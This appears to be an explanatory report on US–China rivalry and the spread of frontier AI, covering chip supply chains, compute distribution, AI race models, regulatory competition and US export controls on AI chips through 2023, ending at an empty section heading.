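# Geopolitical rivalry and the spread of frontier AI to countries with weak oversight

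## What a frontier AI system needs, and where a government can act

A frontier AI system is an AI model, with the software around it, at or near the highest general capability of its time. Few countries can build one. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures the inputs to AI, puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else, and the two governments compete for the lead. Capability also spreads to companies and states that did not develop it, a process called diffusion. Some of the countries that receive it have few rules for AI developers or do not enforce the ones they have. Rivalry between states, differences in their rules, and companies that operate across borders together determine who can build and use these systems. A government's ability to influence this depends first on some physical facts.

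### What a developer needs

A developer needs chips, electricity, data, skilled people and money. Training a model means using enormous amounts of text and other data to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training the model and later running it for users (inference) both require processing power, or compute. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so companies buy specialised AI chips that carry out huge numbers of arithmetic operations in parallel. Because these chips differ in processing power, analysts count them in "H100-equivalents", named after a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000.

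Very few firms can make such chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) traces the supply chain. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design the chips. By late 2025 the five had shipped roughly 20 million. Nvidia designed about half of these, and its chips provided over 66% of the computing capacity in use. All but Huawei send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive and comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in one package.

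Memory and packaging are the tightest bottlenecks in making AI chips. Epoch AI found that the four largest American designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies. A country that learned to make good processors would still be short of AI chips if it couldn't get memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory.

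US chipmakers also depend on China, which supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy and has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

All this hardware has to be located where there is enough electricity to run it. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own disclosures, that the developer of ChatGPT ran about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to supply roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, some three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI and its competitor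 Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Both rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a government can often influence a developer through its cloud provider.

People and data are harder to count than chips and much harder to stop at a border. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that writes about risks from AI, reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that a growing share of them stay there to work. Careful data selection can partly make up for smaller scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters, and credits the pruning, deduplication and curation of data. Similar scores on several benchmarks do not establish similar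 general capability, but the result suggests that chip counts are not a full measure of who can build what.

### Four routes of diffusion

AI capability spreads through chips, remote access, model weights and know-how. These routes differ in whether anyone can undo the transfer.

A government that has allowed a chip sale can refuse the next one, but it has no practical way to recover delivered chips from an unwilling country. Those chips do become less useful for training frontier models over time. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

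Remote access means using chips over a network, by renting them in a data centre in another country. It is the easiest route to close, because the operator can end the rental and the tenant is left with nothing physical. Whatever the tenant trained in the meantime, it keeps. Something similar holds for access to a finished model that stays on its developer's servers. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline within days of its launch, after a US government letter restricted foreign access to it, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts. (ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast on China and technology.)

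A model's weights are its trained parameters, stored as a set of files. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and a thief who copies a closed model's weights can run and alter them too. Deleting the original does not affect the copies, so in practice nobody can recall weights once they have been released or stolen. A government can still limit the hardware available to run them, because even a stolen model needs a great deal of compute to serve many users. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* makes this point about Chinese companies.

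Know-how is what researchers and engineers have learned about making training work, including what fails. It spreads through papers, hiring and conversation, and no authority can make people forget it. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of its abilities, falls between access and know-how. The owner of the original model can cut off access to its outputs, but the model trained on them keeps the abilities it has already gained.

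This difference in reversibility largely explains why governments have concentrated on chips, where a late decision still has some effect.

### How compute is divided among countries

The United States has most of the world's AI compute on any measure, though the measures count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers was located in the United States in March 2025 and about 15% in China. Its data show China at about 40% in early 2022, though Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether that peak was real or came from patchy coverage. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. That leaves around 18% for all other countries together. Stanford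 HAI puts the world's total AI compute capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to the 72% only by coincidence, since these companies also own data centres abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a 2025 review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that US companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment.

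Counting compute by user rather than by location changes China's share in particular. ChinaTalk estimates that roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 consists of chips rented in other countries. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China had. Published ratios of American to Chinese compute therefore differ, and they are hard to interpret without knowing whose compute they count, and where. The location shares above imply an American advantage of about seven to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 to one.

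In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which nationality the companies that own the data centres have, and whose accelerators (AI chips) are inside. A country can do well on the first question and badly on the other two. If it hosts a large American-owned data centre full of Nvidia chips, the compute is on its territory, but the US government has leverage over both the owner and the chips. A Brookings (2026) report on AI sovereignty finds choke points at every layer, from minerals to talent, and recommends "managed interdependence" instead of self-sufficiency. Under this approach, a country maps what it depends on at each layer and spreads the risk over several suppliers and partners.

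### Where a state can act

A government can act where companies make the chips, where the chips are located, where the developer is based, where the developer's owner is based, or where customers buy the product. It can also act according to who the user is. These places can be in different countries. For example, a company in Shanghai could own a Malaysian subsidiary that trains a model in Malaysia on rented Nvidia chips and sells access to it in Germany.

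| Point of control | State in this case | Within its reach | Beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where companies make the chips | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea | New chips, and the machines and memory behind them | Chips already in Malaysia, except through pressure on the operator |
| Where the chips stand | Malaysia | The building, its power supply and its operator | The weights, once a copy has left |
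| Where the developer has its base | Malaysia | The subsidiary's staff, records and registration | Decisions that the parent takes in Shanghai |
| Where the owner is | China | The parent, its managers and its money | The data centre |
| Where customers buy | Germany | The terms of sale, and whether the product may be sold at all | The training itself, and sales elsewhere |
| Who the user is | Any state whose rules turn on identity or nationality | Providers under its law, which must refuse certain users | Users who conceal who they are |

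No state in the table can control the whole chain. Malaysia could inspect the data centre during training, but would have little control over the model after that. Germany sees the model only once it is finished, and has to rely largely on what the seller discloses. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) discusses the hope that states will govern AI through the compute on their own territory, and stresses how uneven that possibility is. A state with no such data centres can act only on the sale and the user.

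Neither the developer nor the customer in this case is American, but the United States probably has more influence than any country except China. Nvidia is an American company, so Washington can require a licence before the chips go to Malaysia. A US rule of 16 November 2026 also requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies with a Chinese ultimate parent more than a small cluster's worth of compute. Operators that already serve such tenants must obtain a licence within ninety days or face restrictions on future supplies. This threat lets a supplier state influence how chips are used after they have been exported. Under the rule's headquarters test, a company belongs to the country where it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters, so the Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese. If the data centre's operator were American, as with nearly half of the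 foreign projects by value in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Washington could also give it orders directly.

A state can restrict who uses a technology even within its own borders. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", even when both parties are in the same American office.

Companies can respond by incorporating, training or deploying where the rules are lighter, which is called regulatory arbitrage. The subsidiary could re-register in another country fairly quickly. Moving the training would take longer, because it needs chips and power in the new location. At present, companies can hardly get advanced chips from outside the American, Taiwanese and Dutch supply chain, except in the small quantities that Huawei supplies.

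### How an export licence works

Most US measures in this field are licence requirements. A licence is official permission to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. According to a guide in the National Law Review, the requirement also covers re-export from one foreign country to another and transfer within a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides the applications. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item (for AI chips, mainly on their measured performance), the destination, the recipient and the use. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, and Country Group D:5 contains the arms-embargoed countries, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter, as it did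 with Anthropic.

BIS's *Part 750* sets out how licence applications are processed. BIS looks at the item, its intended use and the reliability of each party, and may draw on intelligence. It must act on an application within nine days of registering it, for example by approving it, returning it, giving notice that it intends to refuse it, or referring it to other agencies. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. A reviewing agency has 30 days to make a recommendation, and if it sends none, BIS treats it as having no objection. Disagreements go up through a series of interagency bodies and can reach the President. The process must finish within 90 calendar days, but that count is paused for several reasons, such as a check on the buyer abroad, and ChinaTalk reports that processing times have risen steeply in recent years. A licence covers only the items, uses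 and parties in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice, though this does not recover chips already exported.

The review policy often matters more than the procedure. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to, while under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless the applicant shows that the case is exceptional. Case-by-case review starts from neither presumption. A missile-control rule in the Federal Register (2021), for example, contrasts the "strong presumption of denial" for the most sensitive systems with the more flexible case-by-case policy for less sensitive ones. In January 2026, BIS moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to certain conditions, according to the compliance-software vendor Visual Compliance.

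Case-by-case review can be strict, and its outcome is hard to predict. The November 2026 rule uses it without stating any factors officials should weigh. BIS can also return an application without action, neither approving nor denying it, as it did when the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba asked for 1.12 million H200 chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented pool.

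### What weak oversight means

Oversight of AI developers can be weak in three ways. A country may place no binding duties on them. It may impose duties but have no body with the staff, access and technical skill to check whether developers meet them. Or it may have both and not enforce the rules. National AI laws differ a great deal on all three points, and a country with an impressive statute can still lack a capable regulator or fail to enforce its rules.

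A government's oversight of its AI developers can be strong or weak whether that government is a rival or a friend. Discussions of diffusion often assume that weak oversight is confined to countries far from the frontier, but the home country of a leading developer can have it too, in any of the three forms. The stakes are then higher, because the most capable systems appear there first. US export controls provide an example of the third form. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk in June 2026 that the Biden administration had put controls on the export of models and that the Trump administration was not enforcing them, even as it introduced a new restriction of its own. The example is limited because those controls govern who may receive a model and do not impose safety duties on its developer. It does show that a rule can formally remain in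 place in the country with the most AI compute and have little effect.

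## Before October 2022: theories of races and of competition between regulators

Before the United States began to control exports of AI chips by their performance in October 2022, researchers had developed two sets of theories about rivalry and regulation. Race models describe developers who neglect safety because they fear losing. Theories of regulatory competition describe what happens to national rules when companies can choose between countries. Governments also had decades of experience, much of it discouraging, with export controls on weapons and machinery.

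### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

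A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much it minds the rival's win. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. The laggard then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − d, the probability that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The laggard therefore does better by undercutting when s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. A leader that wants to win as safely as possible sets its safety at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is more than 1.

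With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 1, because the laggard then gains nothing by cutting safety to beat the leader.

A government that restricts a rival's chips is trying to increase its lead, d. But if the restriction also increases enmity, e, by making the rival more hostile, the gain in safety can disappear. For example, if the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity grows from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Lead and enmity are both inputs to the model, so it can't be used to predict how much a given restriction would change either one.

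Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more. They assume that each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
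| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind. In this model, the safest condition is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Which of the other two conditions is safer can vary, and public knowledge can be the safer one when µ and enmity are both low.

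More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

The model leaves out much. Capabilities are fixed, all teams feel the same enmity, and the team with the highest score always wins. There are no governments, regulators or chip suppliers. Only the winner can cause a disaster. When capabilities are public, the leader considers only its lead over the second team, so a team in a new country that is far behind makes no difference to the risk, however careless it is.

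### What later models changed

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. A state with a higher score is more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how much more likely. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, it has a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when decisiveness is 50. As decisiveness approaches infinity, the model again gives the d/e result. The laggard's safety is then (1 − e) times the leader's, so at maximum enmity the laggard takes no precautions.

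They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the odds of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy makes a race safer. In their main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as one of their historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its intercontinental missiles without proving how many it had. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles fast. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. The case illustrates their model but doesn't test it, and they acknowledge that decisiveness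 is hard to quantify.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens when the losing state's work is dangerous too. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, so it spends less on them. The loser is usually the less capable state, and often the more reckless one, which adds to the risk. In another extension, they assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, by analogy with research on military casualties. A careful state then lowers its own safety when it races against a careless one. Weak oversight in one country could therefore reduce safety in another, even if no technology passed between them.

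In the d/e result a bigger lead never makes the race more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that this depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. They modelled when states deploy a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it uses the technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A policy of slowing down a hostile rival might therefore keep the rival at just the distance where this gamble looks worthwhile. Stafford and colleagues also found that when states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, research that makes those technologies safer encourages them to take more risk,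 which can cancel or even reverse the benefit.

Researchers still disagree about secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in this model, presumably because neither firm can see whether the other is holding back. In the 2013 model, nobody can agree to slow down, so secrecy does not have this drawback. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) gives two countries the option of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and argues that self-interest could lead them to choose it.

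These models make it hard to say in general whether a bigger lead or more openness makes a race safer, because the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured for AI. Their results on enmity are more consistent. Enmity never makes a race safer in the 2013 model or in that of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

### Race to the bottom or race to the top

Regulatory arbitrage can start a race to the bottom, in which governments lower their standards to keep or attract business. Ship registration is a common example. Every merchant ship sails under a country's flag, and that country's law applies on board. The campaign group NGO Shipbreaking Platform explains in *Flags of Convenience* that there should be a "genuine link" between the flag and the country from which the ship operates. But many registries accept foreign owners with no such link and offer them lower taxes, which is why their flags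 are called "flags of convenience".

A race to the bottom requires a company that can change its legal home cheaply and a government that gains from attracting it. In shipping, an owner can change a ship's flag without changing its route or customers, and the registry collects fees. Most of the harm from an accident may fall on another country's coast. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, more than half of all Japanese-owned ships were registered in Panama at the beginning of 2021. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* reports that the ten largest open registries hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, with Liberia alone at 18.1%.

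But not all open registries have low standards. The trade outlet Offshore Energy reports that Liberia, Malta and the Marshall Islands did well in port inspections in 2024/25. Ports can inspect and detain a visiting ship whatever flag it flies, so a registry whose ships keep failing becomes less attractive to owners. Some owners use smaller registries instead. World Ports' *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* describes a surge in "flag-hopping" as sanctions and regulations tightened, and Offshore Energy reports that registrations are rising in countries such as Gabon and Eswatini.

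The legal scholar Anu Bradford doubts that the race to the bottom is typical. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), she points out that businesses have not moved in large numbers to countries with lax pollution rules, although she accepts that some examples remain. Trade has often made rules stricter. Under the "California effect", manufacturers that had to meet California's strict standards found it cheaper to build everything to those standards, including what they sold in other states.

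Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the European Union has this kind of influence over the whole world, without needing treaties or other countries' cooperation. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she gave five conditions, all of which have to hold:

- The jurisdiction has a consumer market so large that companies can't afford to leave it.
- Its regulators have the expertise and resources to write and enforce rules.
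- It has the political will to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave.
- Companies find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions for different markets.

The last condition can hold for legal, technical or economic reasons. For example, companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in another, and they may find it too expensive to run separate production lines. Bradford calls it a de facto Brussels effect when companies choose to follow EU rules outside the EU, and a de jure effect when other governments adopt similar laws. Companies that already comply often lobby for such laws so that their domestic competitors face the same costs.

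Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to the EU's proposed AI Act and expected both effects for parts of it. Apart from outright bans, the proposal's strictest requirements covered "high-risk" systems, an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would probably offer compliant medical devices and some compliant worker-management systems worldwide, because maintaining two versions means splitting the development process early. They considered this less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. The proposal did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, but they thought developers might still build some EU requirements into these models so that products based on them would comply. These were forecasts from a draft law, made before there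 was evidence of how AI companies would respond.

Both theories can apply to the same AI company. A developer can move training to another country, as a shipowner can move a ship's registration, though less easily. It can't move its European customers, so a rule on products sold in Europe may affect a model trained in Malaysia. But a rule that covers only training in Europe may send the training elsewhere. The Brussels effect doesn't constrain a developer that doesn't want European customers, or that uses its best model only internally.

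### Supplier clubs and their leaks

Exporting countries can also race to the bottom. If one country refuses to sell a sensitive machine, a manufacturer in another country can take the order. Governments have tried to prevent this by forming supplier clubs, whose members agree to control the same goods.

The strictest was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the communist countries from 1950. It had no treaty, but its members kept common lists, and any of them could veto an exception. It still depended on each government to check its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for submarine propellers, with control systems from Norway's Kongsberg, using export papers that described a simpler model. American officials said the machines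 had helped make Soviet submarines quieter, and the sale caused a major political dispute when it became public in 1987.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. Its members share a list of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each government makes its own licensing decisions and none can veto another's sale. Changes to the list need consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block them. China and Taiwan are not members, although Taiwan applies similar controls through its own law.

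The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries set up in 1987, is narrower. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members' restraint slowed some programmes but could not stop non-members from selling. North Korea sold missiles to Iran and Syria, among others, and China supplied Pakistan.

AI chips are in some ways easier to control than missiles, because so few companies can make them or the machines used to produce them. Three or four governments acting together could control most of the supply. That would leave fewer sellers outside the group, but buyers could still get around the controls through false paperwork and resale.

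### The first chip measures

In 2018 the US Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave export controls a permanent legal basis. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had since maintained the controls largely through emergency powers. The act also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. BIS included AI in a list of candidates that November. Its first specific control on AI software, in January 2020, covered only certain programs for analysing satellite and aerial images.

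A Dutch decision about extreme ultraviolet lithography machines mattered more. The machines were on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export them. After pressure from Washington, the Dutch government let ASML's licence for China lapse in 2019. No Chinese chipmaker has received one of these machines from ASML. The block made advanced chips more expensive to produce in China but did not stop production altogether. By mid-2022 SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was using older lithography machines to make some 7-nanometre chips, a generation that TSMC had introduced in 2018.

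The US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan, because they contained too little controlled American content for US law to apply. In May 2020 BIS extended the controls to chips that Huawei had designed and foreign factories made using certain American technology or equipment. Practically every advanced factory used such technology, so they now needed a US licence to supply Huawei with these chips. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August BIS extended the rule to those. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September.

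Export lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule. It gave the United States much of what a supplier club would have provided, without needing other governments to agree. But in 2020 it applied only to Huawei and its affiliates, so most other Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best AI chips.

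## October 2022 to January 2025: export controls set by chip performance

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its chip controls from Huawei and other named companies to every buyer in China. Sellers now needed a licence for any AI chip whose performance reached a set level, and officials would refuse most applications.

### The two tests of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the controls because, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning and monitor its citizens. The rule also covered civilian buyers. BIS argued that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, made it hard for exporters to tell which purchases would end up in weapons.

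The law firm Covington's alert *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) connects the rule to a speech that September by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Sullivan said it now needed as large a lead as possible.

BIS defined the restricted chips with two tests, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

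- Processing power. Multiply the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The result had to be 4,800 or more.
- Interconnect speed. Add up the rates at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, leaving out ordinary memory. The total had to be 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Chips carry out more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying that rate by bit length makes the figures comparable. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. Interconnect speed matters because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results.

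TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so BIS added two more foreign direct product rules, like the one it had already applied to Huawei. It also restricted chipmaking tools so that China couldn't make the chips itself. These controls applied to factories making advanced memory or processors at about 16 nanometres and below. American citizens and residents needed a licence to help such factories in China, even if everything they supplied was foreign.

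### How the A800 and H800 passed

The thresholds closely matched an existing product, Nvidia's A100. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying the two numbers gives 4,992. Its interconnect speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had already told Nvidia in a private letter in August 2022 that the company needed a licence to sell the A100 and the newer H100 to China.

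Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with the same processing power but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* quotes the company's statement to Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. Nvidia also said production had begun in the third quarter, so the company had evidently not waited for the published rule.

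In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had about half the interconnect speed, according to a Reuters source cited in Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*. The H800's processing power was still about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Chinese companies could therefore buy a much more powerful chip than the A100 without a licence, even though the A100 itself required one.

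Slower connections do make chips training a large model spend more time waiting for data from each other, as the hardware site TechPowerUp pointed out. But engineers can reduce the waiting by scheduling calculations while the data is in transit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication. This took skilled work and some computing power, but V3 came close to the best American models of the time.

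### October 2023: total processing performance and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached a similar conclusion about the modified chips a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the 2022 controls were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. BIS removed interconnect speed from its definition of restricted chips, as the National Law Review notes, so manufacturers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the connections.

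The processing test stayed at 4,800, under a new name and with a more precise formula. Total processing performance, or TPP, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Sellers must use the figure for ordinary ("dense") calculations. Many datasheets list a figure twice as high, which the chip reaches only when it can skip certain zeros in the data.

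Dropping the interconnect test meant that a buyer could order many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and combine them into a system as powerful as one made of larger chips. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's processor dies (single pieces of silicon). Cutting a chip in half does not change its performance density. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6, and so does each half, with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres.

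The rule put data-centre chips into two groups:

| Treatment for China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, with a presumption of denial | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence, with a presumption of denial | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

For chips in the groups that need only notice, BIS and other agencies have 25 days to decide whether the seller may go ahead without a licence. Density doesn't matter below a TPP of 1,600, so a designer could escape both groups by cutting the example chip into quarters. The buyer would then need four times as many chips, with more packaging and more connections between them.

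Nvidia's specifications list 312 trillion operations per second for the A100, about 990 trillion for the H100, and 148 trillion for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the revision. The performance figures for the A100 and H100 are their rates multiplied by 16 bits.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
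| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

The A100 and H100 have a TPP above 4,800, so their density makes no difference. The H20 falls outside every category in the rule. Its density is 2.9, and at that density Nvidia would have to notify BIS of sales if the chip's TPP were 2,400 or more. The H20's TPP is less than 2% below that. At its actual TPP, notice would require a density of at least 3.2. The H20's density is low because it has the same large die as the H100, with many of the processing units switched off.

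Nvidia prepared two smaller chips at the same time, each just below a different limit. The L20 had a density of about 3.14, against the limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, against the limit of 1,600.

BIS also required licences to export the stronger group of chips to more than 40 other countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on to China. It would normally approve these sales unless the buyer's parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an arms embargo.

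### Chipmaking tools and the need for allies

The controls on chips depended mostly on Nvidia and TSMC. Chipmaking tools have more suppliers, and several of the most important are outside the United States. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, but Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with them in machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material. If only American companies had stopped selling, Chinese factories could have bought many similar machines from Japan. American companies had no advanced lithography machines to withhold, because the Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of them and Nikon of Japan makes some.

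The United States could claim authority over some foreign machines because they contained American parts, but it preferred that its allies impose their own controls. BIS had described the 2022 chip control as unilateral and promised to replace it if an international export-control group adopted its own. The Wassenaar Arrangement was unlikely to do so, since Russia could block any change to its list. The United States instead negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, and the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023.

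Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The rule didn't mention China, but exporters needed individual approval to sell to China and most other countries. On 1 September the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. It already withheld the next generation, extreme ultraviolet machines, from China. In September 2024 it added two older deep ultraviolet models, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States had claimed authority over these in October 2023 because they could also help to make advanced chips.

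Chinese companies used the interval between the American and Dutch controls to buy chipmaking machines. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. The increase shows how quickly a buyer can stock up when one supplier country acts before another, but it doesn't measure how much advanced capacity China gained, because many of the machines were for older generations of chips.

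### December 2024: memory and foreign-made tools

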